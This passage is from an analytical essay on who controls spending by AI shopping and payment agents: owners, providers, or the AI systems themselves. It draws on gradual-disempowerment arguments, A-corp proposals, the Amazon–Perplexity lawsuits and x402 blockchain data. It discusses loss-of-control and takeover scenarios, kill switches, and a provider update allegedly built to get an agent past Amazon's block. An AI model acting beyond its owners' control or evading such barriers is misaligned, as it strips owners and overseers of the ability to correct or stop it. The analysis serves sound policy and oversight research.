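In this story, owners keep the legal right to dismiss an agent but stop wanting to exercise it. This is a more serious problem for revocable delegation than any failure of the off switch, because an owner whose preferences have drifted leaves the agent running just as a contented owner would. Davidson's main defence is that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who flourish. Kulveit doubts this because culture helps to form people's preferences, and AI may produce most of the culture.

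### What happened to the British Crown

Kulveit illustrates empty authority with the British tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors collected customs duties from about the 13th century, and in that early period the monarch had a large say in the duties and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the monarch's name, but the monarch no longer controls the rates or the spending. AI systems could similarly earn income in the name of human owners who have little say in how it is earned or used.

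One objection is that kings lost their power through conflict. Charles I was executed after fighting a war against Parliament, James II was deposed, George III lost the American colonies in a war, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later British monarchs gave way knowing what had happened to these kings. On this account, the AI equivalent would be machines taking over some countries by force while others surrendered, which is a conventional AI takeover rather than gradual disempowerment.

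British history partly supports both sides. Parliament established by force that it would win a direct confrontation with the monarch. But no monarch has refused assent to a bill passed by Parliament since 1708, and the power to refuse lapsed through disuse without being abolished. Owners who never dismiss an agent could lose the practical ability to do so in a similar way.

The analogy is limited, however, because Parliament consisted of people who wanted the Crown's powers for themselves and could raise an army. A purchasing agent with no property or allies is a much weaker rival. The monarchs also kept their palaces, so the analogy suggests that human owners would more likely lose influence but stay comfortable than become destitute.

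In the same exchange, Kulveit pointed out that property rights hold only while a state enforces them, so people who live on investments depend heavily on the state. Davidson replied that wages depend on the state too. A third participant, answering on Kulveit's behalf, said that a worker who loses their savings can go on earning, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. If nobody could earn a wage, one failure to enforce ownership could ruin people permanently. An owner's right to withdraw an agent's authority also depends on courts recognising it.

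### Companies run by AI and owned by people

If so much depends on ownership, the law could make it more explicit. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company for this purpose, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. AI systems would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was publicly recorded. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

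The human owner would give an AI manager a secret digital key, which lets whoever holds it spend the A-corp's assets and sign contracts for it. The manager could issue more limited permissions, called tokens, to other AI systems and revoke them later. One assistant might be able to view network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. The other party to a transaction would check the token, and a purchase beyond its limits would fail, like a card payment over the cardholder's limit. Each action would leave a signed record that investigators could trace through the chain of tokens to the A-corp and its owner.

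The owner would normally risk only the money they had put in, though courts could hold them personally liable for fraud or for leaving the A-corp with too little capital. An owner unhappy with the AI manager could use company law to withdraw the delegation, by taking all the assets out as dividends and winding up the company. Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to adopt the form voluntarily, and think the law should eventually require it for AI agents that deal with the public.

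They also give up one of the reading's more comforting assumptions, that holding owners liable will be enough. They argue that owners can't monitor everything capable agents do, and that avoiding this work is the reason for having an agent. So the law should also act on the AI systems, by confiscating an A-corp's assets when it does harm. AI managers need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so the threat of confiscation gives them a reason to obey the law even if they don't value obedience.

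The same mechanism can weaken human control over what humans own. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an A-corp could reward its AI workers by letting them spend some of its resources on their own goals. An owner might dislike this but agree to it if the A-corp was doing well. The AI systems would then control part of the surplus in practice, even though the register showed a human owning all of it. This is very close to what a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author predicted, and the owner would have consented to it for ordinary commercial reasons.

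Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. They reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation might go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could keep them out of critical sectors, or let them grow only as they built a record of trustworthy behaviour. These are sensible policies for a government that still answers to its voters. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep answering to voters, and the A-corp proposal doesn't resolve that doubt.

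### What has to be true

The case for revocable delegation depends on several factual assumptions, and some of them could fail while others held:

- AI systems do not acquire property, whether in law, through a human who lends them an account, or through spending allowances that owners never take back.
- The profits from what agents do reach their owners. Small investors would also need access to good enough returns.
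- Owners, or people they trust, get accurate enough information to notice when an agent is serving them badly.
- Withdrawing an agent's authority actually stops it from spending, including through any other agents it has hired. How often owners have tried this, and with what success, is a matter for evidence.
- Owners can afford to withdraw that authority. A firm that would go bankrupt without its agent has a right it can't use.
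- Owners still want to use their power when an agent stops serving their interests, and their idea of those interests hasn't come mainly from the agents themselves.
- Courts and governments go on enforcing human ownership when most people no longer earn wages.
- Most people own something, or receive a share through taxation. Without this, the argument protects only those who already have capital.

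## The case that control passes to AI providers and their owners

An agent's owner may be able to dismiss it at any time but still depends on the company that supplies it. That company writes the software, chooses the default settings and can change the agent's behaviour overnight. According to this argument, providers and their owners therefore gain control as agent spending grows.

### The same figures with different remedies

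Suppose that one provider's agents direct $100 billion of spending in a year, up from $20 billion, and that a third of it goes to ten large merchants. The payment records would look the same whether the provider's executives had steered agents towards those merchants in return for payment or the agents had settled on them for reasons that the executives neither understand nor know how to change.

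If executives control the money, governments can use the remedies they already apply to powerful companies, such as competition law, disclosure rules and wider ownership. If nobody controls it, breaking up the company would give the same problem to several new owners, who would need better-aligned agents, limits on what agents may do alone, and a reliable way to shut them down.

Guarding against agents that nobody can control can conflict with limiting the power of AI providers. A switch that lets a provider halt all its agents at once is a sensible precaution, but it also gives the provider's management power over everyone who depends on them. Spreading agents across many independent operators reduces that power but leaves nobody able to stop them all. If Davidson is right, even solving alignment would probably leave a few humans in charge.

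### What a provider can change without owning the money

A provider's broadest means of control is the model update, because an owner's instructions can stay the same while the provider changes the software that interprets them. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, that includes a shopping agent. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025 and alleges that Perplexity released a version designed to evade it within 24 hours. That update probably did what Comet's users wanted, but a company that can get its agent past a barrier in a day could presumably change which shops the agent prefers just as fast. An outsider could detect such a change by giving the agent identical tasks before and after each update, in a test shop with fixed prices and stock.

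Providers also have less conspicuous control through defaults, such as which shop an agent searches first, which card it suggests and how large a purchase must be before it asks for approval. Under AP2, the agent drafts the conditions of a mandate for its user to approve, so the provider's choices can shape them before the user reads them. Anyone can record the defaults by opening a new account. The proportion of users who ever change them would be more informative, but outsiders would need the provider to publish it.

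When an AI agent shops for someone, its ranking of the products replaces the shop's. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaint that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products without regard to their shopping history. Perplexity replies that Amazon puts advertisements and upselling ahead of efficient purchases (PPC Land, *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*). Each company has a commercial reason to want its own ranking used. If an AI provider sold placement in its agent's rankings, a researcher could open two shops with identical goods and prices, pay for one to appear, and compare their sales through agents. Swapping which shop pays would help to separate the effect of payment from agents' existing biases in choosing products.

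Fees affect an agent's choices mainly when they differ between merchants. A provider that charges every shop 2% earns $4 on a $200 order wherever the agent places it. If one shop pays 8% instead, the provider earns $16 there and has a reason to prefer it. Wagman notes that OpenAI took no cut of Wallet purchases at launch, though that could change. An outsider could survey merchants to track fees as a fraction of agent-directed spending. If the fraction keeps rising and merchants keep paying, they probably have no other good way to reach those customers.

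A provider can also suspend an account. The user keeps their money but loses the agent, perhaps halfway through a task, and whatever it had learned about their preferences. A business that has closed its purchasing department might make concessions to the provider under the threat of suspension alone. Outsiders could count suspensions, measure how long appeals take and check whether suspended users can take their records elsewhere. A cluster of suspensions among the provider's competitors or critics would be hard to explain as ordinary fraud control.

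Finally, the provider may see much of what the owner sees. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for using the site. Amazon says Muse, a new assistant from Meta, appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can use such details without seeing them. Users can monitor what leaves their computer but not what a company does with it afterwards. One test would be to send two agents to buy the same shoes, one with a $150 limit and the other with $200. If the second agent regularly got higher quotes, information about its owner's budget would probably be reaching the seller.

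### A duty of loyalty

Wagman gives the example of a family that asks its agent to plan a holiday for $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. Every payment is authorised, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. The agent may have misunderstood the family, but if the hotel pays the agent's provider for bookings, the family can't tell whether the agent chose it for that reason.

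Wagman proposes a duty of loyalty. Financial regulators faced a similar conflict with brokers and advisers who could earn money from the products they recommended, and responded with rules on disclosure and acting in the client's best interest. Wagman wants enforceable standards that specify whose interests an agent serves, how providers disclose paid influence, and how an independent party can verify that the agent followed its user's instructions.

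Verification is the most important of these, because disclosure helps little when people use an agent to avoid reading the details. A useful check would need a record of the options the agent rejected as well as the one it chose, since a hotel can look reasonable to someone who hasn't seen the cheaper one next to the beach. The duty would be easier to enforce against deliberate steering than against a bias that nobody at the company intended. Because it concerns how providers behave, two companies could supply every agent in the world and still comply with it.

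### Whether a shop may refuse a customer's agent

Companies other than AI providers also have power over agents. An online shop that blocks an agent overrules the customer who sent it, and Amazon and Perplexity have been disputing this in the US courts. Perplexity's Comet assistant was entering customers' password-protected Amazon accounts at their request, without identifying itself as an AI agent. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity on 9 March 2026 to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had obtained. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, by continuing after Amazon told it to stop, even though the customers had given permission. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states,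 suspended the order while it heard Perplexity's appeal.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the hacking law concerns the person who gains access to a computer, and the judges held that this was the customer, who used the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers exchanged screenshots and instructions with the customer's computer but did not communicate directly with Amazon's. Amazon warned that the assistant might miss the best price or product, but the judges found this argument weak and abstract. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that they also thought a ban would reduce consumer choice.

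Amazon asked for a rehearing. According to MLex (2026), Amazon argued that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents and should set the terms on which agents enter their sites. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Legally, the agent was the customer's tool, which fits the revocable-delegation reading. The technical facts fit the concentration reading just as well, because the assistant cannot work without instructions from Perplexity's servers. The judges could decide who entered Amazon's computers without deciding who chose the products. They added that the result might differ for a more autonomous agent, or for a provider whose servers contacted the shop directly. Providers therefore have a legal reason to route agents through their users' computers, but this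 gives users no more say over what the agents choose.

Amazon has since relied more on contract law. On 21 September, Constantin reports, it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which Amazon believes should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). The August ruling left open whether a shop can exclude agents through the terms of service customers accept when they open an account.

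Security is a real concern, but Amazon also has a commercial interest in keeping out other companies' agents. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a larger fight over who will control the relationship with the customer. Amazon has its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and has tested a feature that buys from other companies' websites. If it admitted only its own agents, customers who wanted an agent to shop there would have to use Amazon's. An observer could record which agents each large shop admits and whether admission depends on meeting a security standard or on sharing revenue.

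### A right to delegate

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide such disputes. They define a delegation right as an account holder's right to have an automated agent do what they may already do by hand. The agent acts in the account holder's name and within their permissions, and the account holder must be able to withdraw the delegation. The right doesn't allow the agent to bypass security or collect data at will.

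Their economic model has a user, an agent provider and a platform. Each first invests in making the agent work, and then they bargain over the gains. The model divides the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join. A platform's veto can discourage the other two from investing. Suppose, for illustration, that the arrangement is worth 100 and produces nothing unless all three take part. Each then receives about 33, so the user and the provider together get about 67. If the law protected the agent's access, and the two could secure 60 without the platform's cooperation, their joint share would rise to about 87. If preparing the agent costs them 75, they will do it only with that protection.

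An unconditional right of access has its own drawback, because the provider doesn't bear all the harm its agent causes. Some of it falls on the platform and other users, as extra load or leaked information. Zhang and Xu therefore favour "certified delegation", which protects access for agents that meet verifiable standards for things such as authorisation, auditing and data use, and lets the platform refuse any others. They expect the right balance to vary. For example, their case for restricting agents is stronger for a messaging account than for a shop, because the account contains other people's conversations.

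This is a sensible compromise between users and platforms, but it does less to limit the provider's power over its own users. In the model, the user and the provider are on the same side against the platform, whereas Wagman worries that their interests will diverge. Expensive certification might also shut out small providers and leave users with fewer alternatives. Making loyalty to the user a condition of certification would address the conflict of interest, but it might make it even harder for small providers to compete.

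### Who controls the capital

Even if agents were loyal and shops were open, the provider's profits would still go to its shareholders. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares ways of sharing the gains once AI and robots can do most human work. It orders them by how much control each gives citizens over the capital itself, not just the income from it.

Philanthropy gives citizens the least influence. The owners of the machines make transfers to everyone else because each owner expects the others to keep doing so, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this. A universal basic income pays everyone cash, but citizens influence companies only by electing governments that tax and regulate those companies. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares, so it can also vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever a company moves. Under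 universal basic capital, citizens own assets such as shares, so they receive the dividends and cast the votes themselves.

In the most extreme version of the proposal, each citizen would own particular equipment fitted with a device to direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. The reasoning is that workers have long been able to strike, and once robots do all the work, people could switch off some of the machines instead. Trammell and Ho offer these "kill switches" mainly to show how far the principle could go, and they acknowledge the immense risks of building destruction mechanisms into critical infrastructure.

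Trammell and Ho also give the case for less control. Rich countries already support many people who earn little from work, especially the elderly, and such support could continue. People who received cash could also buy shares if they wanted more security. The state might still do better to hand out capital directly, since many people would save too little, and broad ownership protects everyone from the political influence of the very rich. The state may also be able to manage investments more cheaply than millions of small owners could.

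Trammell and Ho recognise that the scale is only a rough ranking, because a democratically run fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more say than scattered shareholders have, though it would also give considerable power to whoever ran it. Only kill switches, of the five schemes, would offer much protection if humans lost control to AI itself, since shareholders' votes have no effect on AI systems that don't follow their owners' instructions. The switches would have to work without the provider's software, or the provider could disable them.

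### Tests that separate the readings

Four tests could help show whether a provider's owners, its AI systems or its users hold control. The table gives the result to expect from each test in each case.

| Test | Concentration | Loss of control to AI | Revocable delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider orders a change that will cost it money | Its agents comply | Its agents don't comply, or it can't afford to insist | Its agents comply within limits that users set |
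| Auditors trace who gets the gains | Mostly the provider's owners | A growing part serves purposes that no person chose | Mostly the agents' users |
| Users try to change provider | Moving is costly, or there are few rivals | Moving may be easy, but rival agents behave alike | Moving is easy and improves the service |
| The provider updates its agents | Spending shifts towards its partners | Spending shifts in ways the provider can't explain or reverse | Spending follows price and quality |

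The order to change course has to be one that loses the provider money, because almost any agent might comply with a profitable one. Perplexity's alleged overnight update suggests that a provider could redirect its agent quickly in 2025, but that change served Perplexity's business. In a harder test, a provider would order its agents, including those in the middle of long tasks, to stop using a lucrative group of merchants for a month. If the provider could give that order but would lose its customers to rivals by doing so, it would be in much the same position as the board that couldn't afford to overrule its AI.

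The gains are hard to trace in a young industry. Fast-growing companies often reinvest their earnings and pay no dividends, so low payouts to shareholders don't show that AI systems are keeping the money. Auditors would need to find out who approved the reinvestment and whether that person could realistically have refused.

Market share is a poor measure of a provider's power over its users because it doesn't show whether they can switch. A provider with 20% of users may have more power over them than one with 60% if only the larger provider's users can leave in an afternoon with their records and preferences. Agents and payments are also separate markets, so a user could choose among ten agents that all pay through the same two card networks.

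The effect of an update is easier to measure. Suppose that in a fixed set of shopping tasks, a provider's agents choose its partners 30% of the time before an update and 36% afterwards. Over the same weeks, the share going to those merchants from other providers' agents rises from 31% to 33%, perhaps because the merchants have improved their websites. The estimated effect of the update is the difference between the two changes:

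(36% − 30%) − (33% − 31%) = 4 percentage points

With 1,000 independent tasks in each of the four groups, the standard error would be about 3 points, so the result could easily be chance. With 5,000 it would be about 1.3 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

Partners might still gain for an innocent reason, such as a checkout that fails less often, so the test should also include cases where the partner charges more for an identical product and service. If the agents still preferred the partner, investigators could ask the provider to reverse the shift. The provider would be exercising control if it could do so in a day and chose not to, but if it had never ordered the shift and couldn't undo it, that would be evidence that control had passed to the AI.

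## How much agents really pay one another, and whether a human stands at either end

A production web would consist of automated companies that trade with one another and no longer need human customers. If one were forming, early signs might appear in x402, the protocol that lets software pay for digital services without a person approving each purchase. x402 payments go through public blockchains, which anyone can read, whereas banks and card networks keep their records private. By autumn 2026 these blockchains had recorded well over 100 million x402 payments. Most of them moved money between linked wallets, and AI agents may have spent less than $2 million of the total value.

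### How an x402 payment works

Card fees make it impractical to sell a single database query for one cent. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the payment company Stripe charges US online merchants 2.9% plus 30 cents, so the fee on a one-cent sale would be about thirty times the price. The payment protocol x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025, avoids card fees by moving digital dollars on a blockchain. It is named after 402 "Payment Required", a web status code that had gone unused since the 1990s.

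Levine, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, gives the example of Firecrawl, a service that extracts text from web pages for one cent per query. An agent would buy from it as follows:

1. The agent's software sends a request to Firecrawl's server.
2. The server replies with the 402 code, the price and the address of the wallet to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to transfer one cent, usually in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar. The software then repeats the request with the signature attached.
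4. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee. The completed transfer is the settlement.
5. The server sends the text.

The owner's only part in an agent's payment is to put money in the wallet. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* estimates that, at $25 an hour, confirming a payment by hand takes 3 to 10 cents' worth of a person's time, more than the query itself costs.

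None of the five steps requires an AI. A programmer can write a short script that buys the same weather data every hour, and its payments will look exactly like those of an agent that compared several sources and chose that one. Only the agent's payments are agent-directed spending, because the programmer fixed the script's recipient, amount and timing in advance. Voluntary registers of agents don't help much in telling the two apart. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, from a small tracking site, matches only 584 of 39,843 paying addresses, or about 1.5%, to a named agent.

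The ledger also doesn't show who controls a wallet, and one person can own thousands. Investigators usually detect fake activity in cryptocurrency markets by looking for signs of automation, such as identical amounts at regular intervals. This method fails here because real agents are automated too, and often pay the same tiny price repeatedly. Dune, a blockchain data provider, nevertheless labels all these settlements with high confidence as commerce between businesses.

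### What 280 days of payments on Base contain

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of the payments behind the count. It covers every x402 payment the researchers could identify from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase helped to create and the main one for x402. They counted a transfer if it carried the marker of a signed authorisation and came from one of 30 known facilitators. This gave 136.7 million settlements worth $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each.

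Ling and colleagues then checked whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's control. They traced where the paying wallets got their funds and what the recipients did with the money. They grouped wallets that shared a dedicated source of funds and wallets with improbably similar addresses. Large exchanges fund many unrelated people's wallets, so they did not treat an exchange as a link between its customers.

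| Category | Share of payments | Share of value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21.20% | 54.08% | $23.9 million |
| Internal: payer and recipient belonged to one linked group | 63.78% | 16.82% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed: the recipient was outside any group the researchers found | 15.02% | 29.09% | $12.8 million |

Trading with oneself to make a market look busy is called wash trading, and self-payment is its simplest form. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves 27.1 million times, about a fifth of all settlements in the study. All three stopped within the same two seconds, which suggests one operator switched them off.

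Inflating the count costs an operator almost nothing, because the facilitator pays the network's fee and the operator gets the payment back. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million settlements would cost about $356,000 in fees. Operators also have a reason to inflate the count, because public rankings order services by number of transactions and promoters of some cryptocurrency tokens cite the same figures. When the largest facilitator started charging for each settlement on 1 January 2026, the count began its largest sustained fall. Some of the biggest groups of wallets were also winding down that month, so the fee may not have been the only cause.

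The internal category is more ambiguous. A company that holds wallets for its customers might fund them all from one account and use x402 for its own bookkeeping, so payments classed as internal could reflect real purchases. Ling and colleagues therefore include them in their upper limit for independent commerce, adding the internal and unattributed values to get $20.3 million. At the low end, only $187,861 of the unattributed money, an average of about $670 a day, demonstrably reached a service listed in Coinbase's public catalogue.

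The upper figure is 108 times the lower one, and the ledger can't narrow the gap. Most of the unattributed money went to unidentified recipients, which could be private services or other wallets belonging to the payer. Even the lower figure, $187,861, could be too high, because two wallets with no detectable link may have the same owner. The researchers also trained a statistical model on hand-labelled payers, and it classified 88% of the unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured ones. This is weak evidence, because the labellers could easily have mistaken a real agent for a fake one.

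### How much of the money came from agents

Even money that reaches an independent seller may have come from an ordinary script. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) tried to estimate the agents' share. Hodge started with about $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains since May 2025, then removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This left $25.62 million of probable commerce.

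Hodge then applied a permissive test and a strict one. The permissive test counts a payer as a possible agent if its payments average less than a dollar and vary in amount. To pass the strict test, the payer must also have kept this up for months, and must either appear in a public register of agents or have paid more than one seller. The strict test puts agents' share of the screened commerce at 0.6% and the permissive test at 7.5%:

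0.006 × $25.62 million ≈ $154,000

0.075 × $25.62 million ≈ $1.92 million

These amounts cover about 16 months and make up 0.3% to 3.6% of the original $52.7 million. Hodge estimates the agents' 2026 spending at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month. The strict total averages about $9,600 a month, so Hodge's estimate probably reflects the strict test.

The estimate depends heavily on the requirement that amounts vary. Hodge assumes that an agent will explore different products while a script keeps paying for the same one, and acknowledges that this may undercount agents built for a single purpose. For example, an agent that bought the same one-cent market report every morning because it judged that report the best available would count as a script. Excluding sellers with fewer than ten buyers could also remove new businesses whose first customers are agents. But a script that buys from a seller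 with changing prices could pass the permissive test. Under these assumptions, $1.92 million is a reasonable upper estimate, but the true figure could be higher.

Hodge's lower figure is close to the $187,861 on Base, but the two don't confirm each other. Hodge's figure covers money that agents probably sent to any recipient, while the Base figure covers money that listed services received from any sender.

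### Why a count can reach a record while volume falls

News reports in autumn 2026 seemed to disagree about whether agent payments were growing. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported a finding by the analytics firm Chainalysis that x402 payments on Base had risen from about 1,500 in mid-2025 to more than 138 million. A month earlier, *Is there an agentic payments bubble?* (Adams, 2026) had reported that x402 volume was down 93% in 2026.

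The main explanation is that Chainalysis's figure is cumulative, so it can't fall when activity does. On Ling and colleagues' figures, November and December 2025 produced 107 million of the 136.7 million settlements, largely through self-payment and linked groups. Base averaged about 2.1 million settlements a day in November and about 145,500 a day from January to June, a drop of 93%. Separate data from the analytics firm Artemis show a similar drop in a shorter time, from around 731,000 transactions a day in December to 57,000 in February, according to a report republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

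"Volume" can also mean either dollars or transactions, and these don't always move together. CryptoSlate reports that the adjusted dollar value of x402 payments was down 77% from its November peak while the number of transactions was recovering. Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million settlements on Base in the 30 days to early August 2026, or about 388,000 a day. Together they were worth only $639,049, about 5 cents each.

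Removing suspicious payments can reverse the trend. The research firm Four Pillars cites Artemis data from early 2026 showing that artificial activity had dropped from around 90% of transactions to the 20% range. Sandmark's *Polygon Just Overtook Base in the Race for Real AI-Agent Payments* (2026) reported in August that volume without wash trading had passed its previous peak, with most of the growth on Polygon. So total volume could have collapsed while a much smaller amount of real commerce grew.

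Analysts also disagree about which transfers to include and which to remove. Levine compared three figures for the same 30 days: $24 million from x402's own website, about $3 million from blockchain data, and $1.6 million after Artemis filtered out wash trades. Research that Visa commissioned with Artemis counted 109.6 million transactions worth $15 million up to April 2026, after excluding identified wash trades and tests. Ling and colleagues found only 20.5 million transactions outside their linked groups, though they looked at a single blockchain and their data ended two months later. Much of the difference probably arises because they traced who funded each wallet. Chainalysis must be using another rule or an earlier cut-off, because adding Jin and colleagues' July payments to the total on Base for June already gives 148 million.

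Chainalysis has other evidence that the activity is maturing. In late 2025 the median new wallet made its first payment 73 days after receiving money, but by the third quarter of 2026 the gap was 18 minutes. Around 90% of qualifying active wallets also received more money within 30 days. Grigera Naón takes this as a sign that developers are funding continuing work, but a script that moves money around a group of wallets would produce the same pattern. In one group on Base, the central wallet funded a payer and got the money back 16 seconds later.

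The fall in x402 payments provides very little evidence about whether owners can revoke the authority they delegate to agents. It coincided with a new fee and the end of several operators' campaigns, and agents probably didn't choose to make most of the payments that disappeared. A fall in spending could have been good evidence if owners had withdrawn their agents' authority after bad purchases.

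### What public payment records miss

The small amounts on x402 don't mean that agents direct little money overall. Forrester, a research company, describes an Amazon agent called Buy For Me that orders from other shops' websites with the customer's own credit card. These purchases don't appear on any blockchain, and neither do purchases by ChatGPT Wallet users.

Company spending is probably a bigger omission. PYMNTS's *Agentic Payments Give CFOs Usage Pricing With Subscription Discipline* (2026) suggests that the first mainstream business uses of agents may be in areas such as finance, procurement and access to data. If an AI agent selected a freight company and the accounts department paid the invoice by bank transfer, the payment would look like any other bank transfer. One $2 million contract chosen this way would exceed the total that Hodge's permissive test attributes to agents on x402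 over 16 months.

Spending on cloud computing is even harder to measure, because an agent can spend money without making a payment. When it starts more servers on its owner's existing account, the cost appears on the monthly bill alongside whatever employees ordered. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services has introduced budget and time limits for agents' payments. Controls like these could give Amazon and its customers a record of what each agent spent, but outsiders would see it only if one of them published it.

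Even some protocols designed for agents hide most individual payments. Under the Machine Payments Protocol, developed by Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, an agent can authorise a spending limit and then make many tiny payments in a "session". Dune's data includes the opening and settlement of a session but not the individual payments between them. A thousand purchases could therefore appear as only a few entries, whereas on x402 they would usually appear as a thousand.

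### A final-demand test

None of these totals shows whether anyone wanted what the agents bought. Economists separate intermediate purchases from final ones. A bakery buys flour only because it expects people to buy bread, so the flour is intermediate and the loaf is final. A final-demand test applies the same idea to agents by tracing why the paying agent needed the purchase. If another agent asked for it, the test traces why that agent needed it, and so on. The payment passes if the trail reaches a human who wanted the result. It fails if the trail ends or loops back without reaching one, and it remains unresolved if the records run out first.

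Someone who only wants to inflate the number of payments doesn't count as the human at either end, because any payment would do that equally well. Profit is harder to judge because almost every company has human owners who would like more of it. If that wish were enough, even a production web could pass. A stricter rule is to count profit only when it reaches a person who can spend it. If agents keep reinvesting the money, the payment remains unresolved until somebody takes some out.

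Levine describes StableEnrich, a service that combines business data from providers such as Apollo and Google Maps and sells it to sales teams, whose agents automatically pay pennies per request through x402. Suppose a salesperson who sells dental equipment asks an agent for the contact details of 200 dentists, and the agent pays 3 cents for each. The ledger would show 200 payments between two wallets, worth $6 altogether. The payments trace back through the agent to the salesperson, who wanted the list, and the people who own and work for the service earn part of the $6. There are humans at both ends, although none of them approved a payment.

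Confirming this would require the salesperson's instructions or the agent's records, since the ledger shows only the wallets. Passing the test also doesn't prove that the human is in control, because the salesperson may not know that a cheaper supplier exists or that the agent bought the same list last week.

The largest internal group on Base, which Ling and colleagues identify by its advertised name, lnpay, gives the opposite result. A funding wallet supplied 337 other wallets with $40 or $50 each, and these wallets sent 31.6 million payments, averaging 1.3 cents, to one central wallet. The central wallet returned $408,848 of the $415,765 it received to the funding wallet. The paying wallets had themselves received $1.26 million in x402 payments, all but $314 of it from one another. The trail leads back to the funding wallet, and no outside customer appears on it.

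Ling and colleagues don't accuse the operator of anything, and they classify the payments as internal because a little of the money did leave the group. Some or all of the payments would pass if the operator showed that they matched customers' requests.

A failure of this kind isn't evidence that machines have stopped needing people. Someone set up the wallets, apparently for their own reasons, and could presumably stop them. The loop bought no electricity, computer chips or raw materials, all of which a production web would have to buy. The loss-of-control reading would gain support if agents in a failed loop had bought costly inputs from many independent agents, the output had gone mainly to still more agents, and no owner could explain what it was all for.

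Payments on the Base blockchain flow from groups of payers to central wallets and rarely pass through a chain of intermediaries. Among the 40 busiest recipients, the typical pair had no payers in common, whereas companies in a trading network would share many customers and suppliers. Ling and colleagues caution that ordinary billing can also produce this pattern, so it doesn't prove that the payments are fake. But it is good evidence that agents were not running a self-contained economy on Base by June 2026.

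The timing of payments offers a hint of human demand. Ling and colleagues scored how strongly each payer's activity followed a 24-hour cycle, with 0 meaning the same rate all day and night. Among payers with at least 50 payments, the median score was 0.79 for those using listed services outside any known group, compared with 0.08 for those in the fictitious category. The higher score is consistent with people giving agents work during the day. But a script that runs every morning would also score highly, so timing can't show whether human demand was behind a particular payment.

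If agents trade in longer chains, total payments will become even less informative. Suppose a person pays an agent $1 for a report, the agent spends 60 cents on data, and the data seller's agent spends 30 cents on computing. The payments add up to $1.90, but the final purchase is only $1. Total payments could double without any rise in final purchases if agents split the same work into more steps. A rising ratio of total payments to final purchases could mean greater specialisation or a growing separation from human demand, and auditors would have to trace samples of payments to find out which.

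The fictitious payments on Base, which make up 54% of the value, fail the test. On the evidence so far, lnpay's payments fail too. Most of the other 46% is unresolved for now, because ledger data alone can't show that a payment passes. An AP2 mandate could supply the missing evidence for a single purchase, since it ties the payment to conditions that a person approved, but it wouldn't show why the seller's agent then bought something else.

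## What revocation and override rates reveal about human control

Records of how often owners dismiss or correct their agents seem more relevant to human control than payment records, which show how much agents spend but not whether their owners could have stopped them. Owners would probably intervene less often if they were losing control of their agents, but they would also intervene less often if the agents were doing a good job or if they had stopped checking.

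### Three rates and their denominators

Revocations, overrides and reversed purchases each need a rate of their own:

revocation rate = mandates that owners revoke in a month / mandates active in that month

override rate = agent decisions that owners stop or reverse / all agent decisions

reversal rate = agent purchases that owners cancel, return or dispute / all agent purchases

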